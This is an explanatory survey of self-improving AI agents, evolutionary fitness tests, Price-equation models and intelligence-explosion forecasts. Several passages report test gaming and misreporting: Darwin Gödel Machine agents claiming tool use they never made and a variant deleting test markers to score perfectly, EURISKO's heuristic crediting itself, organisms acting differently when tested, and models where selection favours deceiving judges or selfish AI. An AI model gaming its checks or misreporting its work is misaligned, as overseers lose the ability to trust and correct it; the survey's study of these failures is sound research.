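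The value of selection also seems to depend on the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive and ELITE with one proposal per generation both make one change at a time and keep it if the program still works. The first gained three points on SWE-bench with a 2024 model, and the second gained almost 22 on SWE-bench Pro with a 2026 model. The benchmarks, checks and starting agents also differed, so the model may not explain the whole gap. But STOP gave a similar result. Its loop made progress with GPT-4 and went backwards with weaker models.

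Agent code still matters when the model is good. Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, starting from an established human-designed agent. Ten generations raised its score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3%, and its scores on the other two benchmarks by 8 and 6 points. The model did not change, so it had been capable of more than it achieved with the original agent code.

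Selection and directed mutation can also help each other, because the tests that score agents also produce records that can guide edits. In the Gödel machines, each edit responds to the record of one failed task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the editor compare two records from the archive, which can show the same agent on two tasks or agents from two lineages on the same task.

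Comparing failures across tasks can narrow the search for a fault. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on ten parts of its code, one of which is faulty. An editor that sees only this failure and picks a part at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model, assuming the comparison is sound. If two unrelated faults caused the failures, the comparison could lead the editor to pick the wrong part.

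With this method, changes to the agent code alone raised the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same agent code. The archive provides evidence about what to change as well as parents to choose from, so the tests, which earlier systems used mainly for selection, also help direct the next mutation.

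## Do successive generations keep getting better?

Each generation improves on the last only if selection adds more to average fitness than mutation takes away. The population geneticist George Price wrote this balance as an equation in the early 1970s. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from that equation to work out what might happen when programs design their own successors. The equation covers one generation at a time, so it doesn't give the long-run speed of improvement, which depends mostly on how much harder each gain is to find than the one before.

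### The Price equation

A variant's fitness here is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. For average fitness, the equation is

change in the average = V/f̄ + M,

where f̄ is the average fitness and V is the variance, the average squared distance from f̄. V/f̄ is the selection term. M is the mutation term, the average difference in fitness between offspring and their parents. In the example of the eight switches, M was zero because the helpful flips cancelled the harmful ones.

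Suppose half of a population is variant A, with a fitness of 3, and half is variant B, with a fitness of 1. The average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection adds 0.5 to the average. Blind mutation turns a fifth of A's offspring into B and does not change B's offspring. A's offspring then have an average fitness of 2.6, which is 0.4 less than their parents'. A produces three quarters of all offspring, so M, the effect of mutation on the average, is −0.3. The average therefore rises by 0.2.

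| Generation | Average | Selection term | Mutation term | Next average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | +0.50 | −0.30 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2.20 | +0.44 | −0.33 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 2.31 | +0.39 | −0.34 | 2.36 |
| Long run | 2.40 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 2.40 |

The average stalls at 2.4, although A's fitness is 3. As A becomes more common, fitness varies less, so selection raises the average less, while mutation damages more copies of A. If three quarters of A's offspring turned into B, the average would fall from the start, dropping from 2 to 1.375 in one generation, and A would eventually die out. Without mutation, M is zero, and the average can never fall because a variance cannot be negative. Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" of 1930 is a version of this result.

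Directed mutation can make M positive. Suppose a proposer damages only a tenth of A's offspring and turns 40% of B's offspring into A. In the first generation, the damage lowers the average by 0.15 and the repairs raise it by 0.2, so M is +0.05 and the average rises to 2.55. The average can't keep rising with only two variants. As B becomes rare, the proposer has little left to repair, and the average levels off at about 2.76.

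To keep M positive, the proposer has to produce designs better than A. In a population entirely of A, the variance is zero, so selection has no effect. If the proposer turns a tenth of the offspring into B and a fifth into a new variant with a fitness of 5, M is +0.2, and all of that generation's gain comes from mutation. ELITE's first successful generation was similar, since six of its seven edits helped.

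Variants can also differ in how well their offspring survive mutation. Suppose one variant leaves three copies but mutation ruins half of them, while another leaves two copies and mutation ruins a tenth. The first has 1.5 working offspring on average and the second has 1.8. After ten generations, the second variant has about six times as many working descendants, despite its lower fitness. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a low, broad peak of fitness can win against a tall, narrow one, and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. A self-editing agent whose code tolerates clumsy edits might have the same advantage, which would not show up in its own test score.

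### A tree of programs

Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, so a population under steady conditions settles into a stable mix of variants. A program that designs its successor could produce one that has little in common with it. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so Harris treats a return to an earlier program as practically impossible. In this model the possible programs form an endless tree, and each program has some probability of designing each of the programs that branch from it. People set a program's fitness, which is how much computing power its descendants get, but they don't control which successors it designs.

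What matters in the long run is how fast a program's whole lineage grows. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent,

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases,

where Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, relative to its founder. The exponent is the growth factor per generation, averaged by multiplication rather than addition. Suppose one lineage has an average fitness of 2.5 in every generation, and another alternates between 4 and 1. Both have an ordinary average of 2.5, but two generations multiply the steady lineage by 6.25 and the uneven one by 4. After ten generations the steady lineage is about nine times as large. Its exponent is 2.5, and the other's is 2.

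A lineage whose long-run growth exponent is lower than the whole population's eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well its founder scored. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also rates agents by their descendants, but it uses the descendants' test results so far instead of long-run growth.

The exponent can fall from parent to child but never rise, because the parent's lineage already includes the child's. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which the first program has a fitness of 1 and every program has two equally likely children, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8, halving each time. Taking the better child every time leads towards a fitness of 2. After one bad first step, fitness is 1/2, and all the later improvements together can bring it back only to 1, so an early design mistake in this tree is permanent.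 The lineage of every program off the best path eventually dies out.

### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

Selection can choose only among programs that have been designed. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero however computing power is allocated. Harris therefore looks for conditions that rule this out.

If every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a child at least as fit as itself, which is a mild condition, then the population's long-run growth is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. For example, if η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 10, long-run growth is at least 1. Average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

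For average fitness to converge, every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a *locked* copy of itself, which can only make clones. An ordinary copy isn't enough, because it goes on designing new programs and its descendants may be worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average converges to the highest value the lineage can reach.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the limit on fitness is 10 and each program turns a tenth of its offspring into locked copies. Unlocked programs can then multiply at most ninefold per generation, even with a fitness of 10. Once a program with a fitness of 9.5 appears, its locked copies multiply 9.5-fold per generation. Only locked copies of fitter programs can grow as fast, so everything else becomes a negligible share of the population. The same argument works for any fitness below 10.

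This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The highest reachable fitness depends on what the first program and its descendants can design, and may be far below what is possible. The theorem also sets no time limit for reaching it. Gains are preserved because almost the entire population eventually consists of locked copies that design nothing new, while a shrinking share keeps searching. An archive of unchanged earlier agents, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, similarly protects old gains without filling up the population.

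If fitness has no upper limit, the average still reaches arbitrarily high values, but a large share of programs may be worthless at any given time. This can happen when a very fit new program outgrows all earlier ones but most of its children are worthless. Harris leaves open whether the average could keep falling back to low levels.

### Usefulness and deception

High fitness is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of a reward for real usefulness and a reward for deceiving the people who judge the programs. If the conditions for convergence hold, and some programs can approach both maximums at once, evolution maximises both rewards given unlimited time. For example, if usefulness can contribute up to 8 points and deception up to 2, the population's fitness approaches 10, which requires nearly all the possible deception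 even though the reward for it is small.

The result depends on the assumption that a program can be as useful and as deceptive as possible at the same time. If deception took effort away from useful work, selection would favour whichever mixture of the two scored highest, and that might include little deception. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with automatic tests. Programs could still exploit faults in the tests, but selection would no longer favour the ability to deceive people.

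Convergence is also poor protection against rare disasters. If the expected benefit of a program varies smoothly with its fitness and has a lower limit, the population's expected benefit converges along with its fitness. But if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the harm from even a vanishing share of bad programs could outweigh the benefit of all the good ones.

In the model, programs don't communicate, form coalitions or react to people, and they can't change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Because the model is a tree, a program also can't combine two earlier programs or reuse parts of an old one. This is its biggest difference from current systems. AlphaEvolve puts several earlier programs in each prompt, and the Mendel Gödel Machine compares agents from different lineages. A good idea can therefore pass between lineages, and later programs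 can undo an early mistake.

### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

A population can keep improving forever and still never pass a fixed level. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total can never exceed

10/(1 − 0.8) = 50.

The table compares this with gains that grow by 10% each round and with an intermediate case, in which the gain in round *n* is 10/*n*.

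| Rounds | Total if each gain is 80% of the last | Total if the gain is 10/*n* | Total if each gain is 110% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 29 | 159 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 11,639 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75 | about 10⁴³ |

In the intermediate case, the total grows without limit, but only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 23 points. After 50 rounds, the total is still lower than that of the series with a ceiling.

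Recursive self-improvement can raise the limit on a system's total gain without removing it. If the first gain is 10 and each later gain is 80% of the one before, the total can't exceed 50. If a better proposer raises that ratio to 90%, the limit rises to 100. The system would pass the frozen-copy test, but its gains would still shrink toward zero.

Gains of different kinds can also multiply. A developer might improve the chips, the training method, the agent code and the way many copies work together. If six such levels each improved tenfold before slowing down, the total gain would be a millionfold, even with logarithmic returns at every level and no acceleration. But the gains multiply only if the levels don't depend on the same scarce resource. For example, running more copies with faster code helps little if every copy is waiting for the same experiment to finish.

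Benchmark scores are a bad guide to how a system's gains change from one generation to the next. If a score is capped at 100%, the gains must eventually shrink, regardless of how the system's abilities are changing. Researchers measuring the trend therefore prefer quantities without such a cap, such as how much less computation a program needs to reach the same performance.

### Returns to research effort

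Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability results from using present ability to improve it. Its main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the difference evolved in a few million years. If each improvement had made the next one much harder, getting from an ape's abilities to a scientist's should have taken a far bigger brain or far more time. This is some evidence that improvements don't quickly become much harder to find. It is less informative about a feedback loop, because apes did not design the next generation of brains.

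Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, frames the question in a way that data can help answer. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Once there are enough papers, software becomes twice as efficient, and the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency requires more papers because the easiest ideas have already been found. The table shows what happens if the number of papers needed triples each time, and if it grows by only 50%.

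| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, growing by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number triples, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. If the number grows by half, each doubling takes only 0.75 times as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Infinitely many doublings are impossible, so something would have to stop them, but a lot of progress could happen first.

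Forethought measures the balance by the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because AI researchers multiply faster than the problems get harder, and slows if *r* is below 1. In this model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which is 63% as long if *r* is 3 and 135% as long if *r* is 0.7.

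Progress can be fast even as it slows. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought reports these central estimates from the research group Epoch AI:

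| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

The estimate for image recognition could plausibly range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised their overall figure to between 1 and 4 because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power had grown throughout the period but would not grow in the case they were considering, and this final range is too wide to settle the direction of the answer.

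Computer hardware has had a much higher *r*, about 7 by Davidson's estimate, yet chips have not improved explosively. This is because people did most of the research on chips, and the number of people did not grow with the chips' power. A high *r* produces acceleration only if the thing that improves also does the research.

Ho and Whitfill collected newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and stressed how poor the data are. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the central values of these estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The measure of research effort was the number of different people who had published papers in a field, so a beginner counted as much as a leading researcher.

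Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out a possible speed. They write the pace of progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ,

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour adds. If AI does all the research and the amount of it grows in proportion to A, then *r* is λ/β. Averaging over the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

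A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect less than twice, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Growth in computing power over the same years may explain part of the high estimate. The speed of the acceleration also depends on the separate values of λ and β. Halving both leaves *r* unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

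Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Some ideas work well only with a lot of computing power and would have looked less valuable if computing power had stood still, which makes past estimates too high. The estimates may be too low if one excellent AI researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could. Models of this kind have also been checked only against economies and industries growing by a few percent a year.

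Whatever its present value, *r* must eventually fall below 1, because no program can improve without limit on fixed hardware. Nobody knows how far away that point is. To estimate it for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Tom Houlden, Davidson asked various people how much more efficient software could become than the brain. In the discussion of the paper, he accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than its calculations allowed.

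### Work that AI cannot yet do

All these estimates of *r* apply once AI does all AI research. Before general AI, people would probably still do some of it, and their share limits the speed-up. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so research can go at most ten times as fast. Automating 99% raises the limit to 100. Making the same AI cheaper to run, or running more copies of it, doesn't raise the limit.

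*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its condition for acceleration on two effects of improving AI: effective computing power increases, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In the long run, research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of these effects allows. Suppose each doubling of AI software would double effective computing power, but the shrinking human share would let research capacity grow at only half that proportional rate. If ideas get harder to find at a rate between the two, progress slows down, even though it would accelerate if efficiency were the only constraint. A self-improving system that only gets better at what it already does would therefore reach this limit before general AI.

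Sceptics often point out that feedback is common but rarely leads to an explosion. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a factory that spends $10 million a year making its product. It spends $5 million on research and finds a process that is 3% cheaper. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and cannot finance a growing series of improvements. The example shows how feedback can die away when *r* is below 1, but its figures are invented, and the returns in AI research may be higher.

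### Lossy self-improvement

In his Interconnects essay predicting roughly linear progress, Nathan Lambert argues that each turn of the loop loses something, partly because the targets are narrow. An agent can lower a single measure of a model's error, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. A model with lower error also isn't always more useful.

Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, so the thousandth copy contributes much less than the tenth. People also have to find work for the agents. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anybody could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Finally, companies have to decide who gets their computing power, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of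 it to an isolated loop.

The losses reduce the returns, but progress can still accelerate if the losses are small. The limit on human attention would also matter less if agents could assign work to one another. On one measure, progress has so far been faster than linear. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three since 2024. Spending and computing power also rose steeply, so we can't tell from this trend how much of the acceleration came from AI's own work.

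### Experiments and training time

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so adding researchers without adding computers might mostly lengthen the wait to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far extra thinking can replace extra computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their basic model, it replaces computing power easily, so software could improve rapidly on fixed hardware. In a second model, which accounts for the growing computing power that frontier experiments need, it hardly does so at all, and thinking alone would not be enough for rapid improvement. Whether software could improve rapidly on fixed hardware therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

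There is some evidence that successive generations can keep getting better. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on prompts and agent code, which take little computing power to test. But an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, and researchers may have to run the large experiment to find out which ideas fail.

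Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, so if every generation needed one, there could be at most four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers had ideas. Ord examines how such delays between rounds affect an intelligence explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Developers could use some of their gains to shorten the runs. In Forethought's example, a thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency allows a system to use ten times as much effective computation and still finish training in a third of the time. If each run is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, the delays add up to a finite total, like the doublings that fit into eight months.

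Changes to agent code avoid most of this delay, but they can only draw on what the model can already do. The gains will therefore probably shrink until someone trains a new model.

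## What can serve as the test of fitness, and what does it favour?

A selection loop improves whatever its fitness test measures, which may not be what its designers want. The test therefore affects how much the loop can improve a system and what kind of system it produces.

### What a usable test needs

A usable test has to run automatically and use few resources per result, since a loop may need thousands of results. It has to give partial credit so that selection can build on small improvements. It should be hard for a candidate to raise its score without doing what the designers wanted. The score also has to depend on the ability the designers are trying to produce.

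Lenat concluded from his work on EURISKO that a program can make discoveries only in a field where it can carry out or simulate experiments. Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, is almost unexplored, but a program cannot test its ideas there. It could ask a human expert instead, though Lenat thought this never worked quite as well as experimenting. A program that experiments in a simulated world built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could not discover Einstein's.

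The speed of a computer program comes close to meeting all the conditions. A computer can often time a program in seconds, and a program that runs 2% faster gets a slightly better score. The main loophole is that a program can be fast because it does the wrong thing. EURISKO found that in LISP code, NCONC, which joins two lists by altering the first, could replace APPEND, which makes a copy. This saved time but was sometimes wrong, because another part of the program might still need the original list. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs would catch many such errors, as long as the old version is right and the inputs are varied.

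Skill at improving other programs is much harder to test, because the only way to measure an improver is to test the agents it produces. If a coding agent needs five hours of computing to attempt 60 tasks, then imp@50, which scores an improver by the best of 50 agents it produces, takes 250 hours and gives a single noisy number. As with the olympiad graders, an easily fixed fault in the starting agent can inflate that number. A short trial also misses the benefit of some changes, because they help only later descendants.

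Most systems therefore use a substitute, such as the coding scores in Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper reports that these scores only roughly predict how well an agent's descendants will do.

The table compares the three tests. The easiest one to run is the least closely related to self-improvement.

| Condition | Speed of a program | Score on coding tasks | Skill at improving |
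|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Yes | Yes | Yes, through descendants |
| Time per result | Seconds | Hours | Days or weeks |
| Partial credit | Very fine | One step per task solved | Yes, but noisy |
| Hard to game | If the test also checks outputs | Partly | Partly, and an easy starting point inflates it |
| Link to self-improvement | Weak | Moderate | Direct |

### How candidates game a test

A candidate can game a test without intending to. Selection keeps whatever scores well, so if a loophole is easier to reach than the intended ability, selection will probably reach the loophole first. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected experimental results. These were the best of 90 submissions, so they can't show how often gaming happens, but Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended test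 and the actual one is probably the most common surprise in the field.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them high speed for no effort. Some added a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

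Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. When he scored creatures on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, he sometimes got tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on the height reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung high into the air without a jump.

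Tests of software have similar loopholes. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. When one test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. Another test compared a program's output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the test gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

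The most worrying case involves digital organisms that copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to keep their copying rate from rising, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The rate stayed level for a while and then rose again. Ofria had always used the same inputs in the test environment, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

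Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Certain tasks sped up an organism's copying, and some organisms evolved to perform them only part of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster than its rivals. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. These short programs evolved to behave differently during the test without understanding it.

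A candidate has even more ways to game a test that it can edit. In EURISKO, the heuristic H59 quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat could not see why until close monitoring showed that it was adding its own name to the discoverers of each valuable conjecture. An ordinary safeguard would not have stopped this, because the heuristics could have edited the safeguard too, which is why EURISKO needed a protected core of code.

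The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case. Its agents sometimes reported using a tool when they had not, so Zhang and colleagues ran the system with a test for such false reports. One variant got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the markers that the test relied on. The researchers noticed this when they examined the variant's changes.

People usually discovered these tricks by looking at what a candidate did, often after it scored suspiciously well. A faster loop leaves them less time to look at each candidate.

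### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

A test with no loophole can also fail if following its score leads to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a test deceptive. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer escapes by pushing both fingers further in, which looks like a step away from the goal. A loop that scored only the distance between the fingers would never find this escape.

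They studied deception with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that gave the direction of the goal. The ordinary fitness test scored how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. Suppose a dead end is 10 steps from the goal in a straight line, but the real route first leads 60 steps away. A robot stuck in the dead end scores better than one that is still 60 steps away on the right route, so selection removes the more promising robot.

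Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal except to check whether a robot has reached it. It rewards robots for doing something that earlier robots have not done. The score of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are those behaviours. In the maze, a natural measure of distance is how far apart two robots finish. With *k* = 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 steps from its nearest predecessors scores 2, while one that finishes 20, 22 and 24 steps from them scores 22. If the score is above a threshold, the behaviour joins the archive, which makes repeating it less rewarding. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, another one there earns almost nothing.

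Both searches evolved the networks in the same way, starting with small ones and gradually adding parts. Novelty search needed significantly fewer trials than the ordinary search to find a network that reached the goal. It also solved the harder maze much more often, because the ordinary search tended to get stuck in the dead end near the goal. In a second experiment, novelty search produced simulated two-legged walkers that went significantly farther than those from the ordinary search.

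This works because a maze allows only a limited number of behaviours. A huge number of networks drive the robot into the same wall, so novelty search doesn't have to try them all. Similarly, a walker can fall over in only a limited number of ways, and after that it can do something new only by staying upright for a while. A coding agent has far more ways to behave, and most of the new ones are new ways to fail, so somebody has to decide which differences count. Novelty search can also reward a bug, since a simulator fault that threw a robot across the maze would count as very novel.

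The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, with its low-scoring agents, is a weaker form of the same idea.

### Held-out tests

Even a sound test exaggerates progress if the loop uses it to choose the winner. Suppose 80 agents can each solve half of all possible tasks, and a loop tests each of them on 50. If their results are independent, the top score will average about 67% through luck alone. On 50 new tasks, that agent would probably score close to 50%.

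The usual remedy is to keep some tasks out of the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides each dataset into three parts. Agents can see results on the training tasks when they plan their edits, results on the validation tasks determine which agents the search favours, and the test tasks are used only after the search is over.

Held-out tasks correct for luck and for a narrow fit to particular tasks, but not for faults in the test itself. A program that always returns an empty list would pass the held-out sorting tests too. A different benchmark is a stricter check because it probably has different loopholes. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved on SWE-bench on a second benchmark, Polyglot. It scored 28.9%, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. Much less carried over in the other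 direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the agent evolved there.

### Tests that evolve

A fixed test stops being useful when most candidates get nearly full marks, and some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no automatic test. One answer is to let the test evolve along with the candidates. Researchers have long tried this by making candidates compete against each other, hoping for an arms race. Lehman and Stanley list the common failures: both sides settle into mediocre play, they cycle through the same strategies, or one gets so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from it.

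The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a recent attempt to avoid these problems. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that a species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The system evolves agents that do the work together with evaluators, which are also agents, that grade it:

1. For a period called an epoch, one evaluator grades all the work and cannot change.
2. Meanwhile the search produces rival evaluators and scores them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with judgements from people or objective tests.
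3. When the epoch ends, a rival replaces the evaluator only if it has a better score on the anchor.
4. The system then deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator, and regrades earlier work when it needs to.

The score in the third step is a cautious estimate. The system works out a range of plausible success rates from an evaluator's right and wrong judgements and takes the rate at the fifth percentile. An evaluator right 9 times out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one right 80 times out of 100 gets about 0.73. The second would win, because there is more evidence that it is good.

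Iacob and colleagues compared this system with one whose evaluators stay fixed. It combines the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method with the editable agents of Hyperagents.

| Work | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | Tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Programming (Polyglot) | Tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Scientific papers | Share that AI reviewers accepted | 21.8% | 38.8% |
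| Olympiad proofs | Average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming results are the most reliable because ordinary software tests measured them. Those tests also guided the search, with an evolving code reviewer giving a second opinion. The gain on papers is harder to interpret because only AI reviewers judged them, and one of the four reviewers had evolved in the same system. The strictest reviewer accepted 1% of the papers from the fixed system and 2% from the evolving one. The new writers may have become better at writing, or only better at satisfying AI reviewers.

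One objection is that a system that sets its own tests could raise its scores by making the questions easier or the grading more lenient. The proof results give this some support. Three graders marked the proofs, and one of them had evolved alongside the prover. With all three, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 and an established human-designed prover averaged 4.07. Without the evolved grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the evolved prover's lead came entirely from that grader's scores. The evolved prover still beat the system with fixed evaluators, which averaged 3.60. The margins of error are too wide for any of these differences to be reliable.

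Iacob and colleagues answer the objection with the anchor. Agents can't edit it or the scoring program, so human judgements and objective tests still decide which evaluator takes over. They also prove a limit on how much worse a mistaken replacement can be than the old evaluator. If every evaluator's measured score is within 3 points of its true score on the anchor, the new one can be at most 6 points worse.

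This protection extends only to work that resembles the anchor. For papers, the anchor was a set of past accept-or-reject decisions, but the evaluators had to grade papers written by AI. In the system with fixed evaluators, the reviewer accepted AI papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the past decisions, slightly fewer than the lenient reviewer. But this method treats all the collected papers as bad, although no person had judged them.

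ELITE takes the opposite approach and uses no task scores. This leaves no benchmark to game, but the method then relies on a language model's assessment of its own edits.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Selection can also produce traits that nobody wanted. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection is already acting on AI systems and will make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply to this argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. They call an AI selfish if it unconditionally pursues its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want.

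Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must inherit those differences. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ, developers keep and copy the successful ones, and new versions resemble old ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves under special conditions, such as between relatives or where others can return a favour, and Hendrycks doubts that those conditions will hold for AIs far more capable than people. He also expects competition to push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents, even deceptive ones that seek power.

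Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. A dog that attacks people is unlikely to have puppies, because people decide which dogs breed. Selfishness is typical of blind natural selection, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the broad sense of "natural selection" to show that it applies to AI and the narrow, blind sense to show that it is dangerous.

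Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and release, and generally try to weed out those that behave badly. Boudry and Friederich think who does the selecting matters more than where the mutations come from. A breeder who keeps only gentle dogs will get gentler dogs even if every mutation is random.

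Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Flying has become much safer in a competitive industry, because passengers demand safety and governments regulate it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders didn't understand genes either, and although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, their selection was not blind in the sense that favours selfishness.

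Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might select AIs for killing. They also concede that domesticated animals can go feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and very dangerous if the systems began to copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power and money. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) adds that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle and sheep. He says that he now takes evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich has become less worried about them but still fears other kinds of AI disaster.

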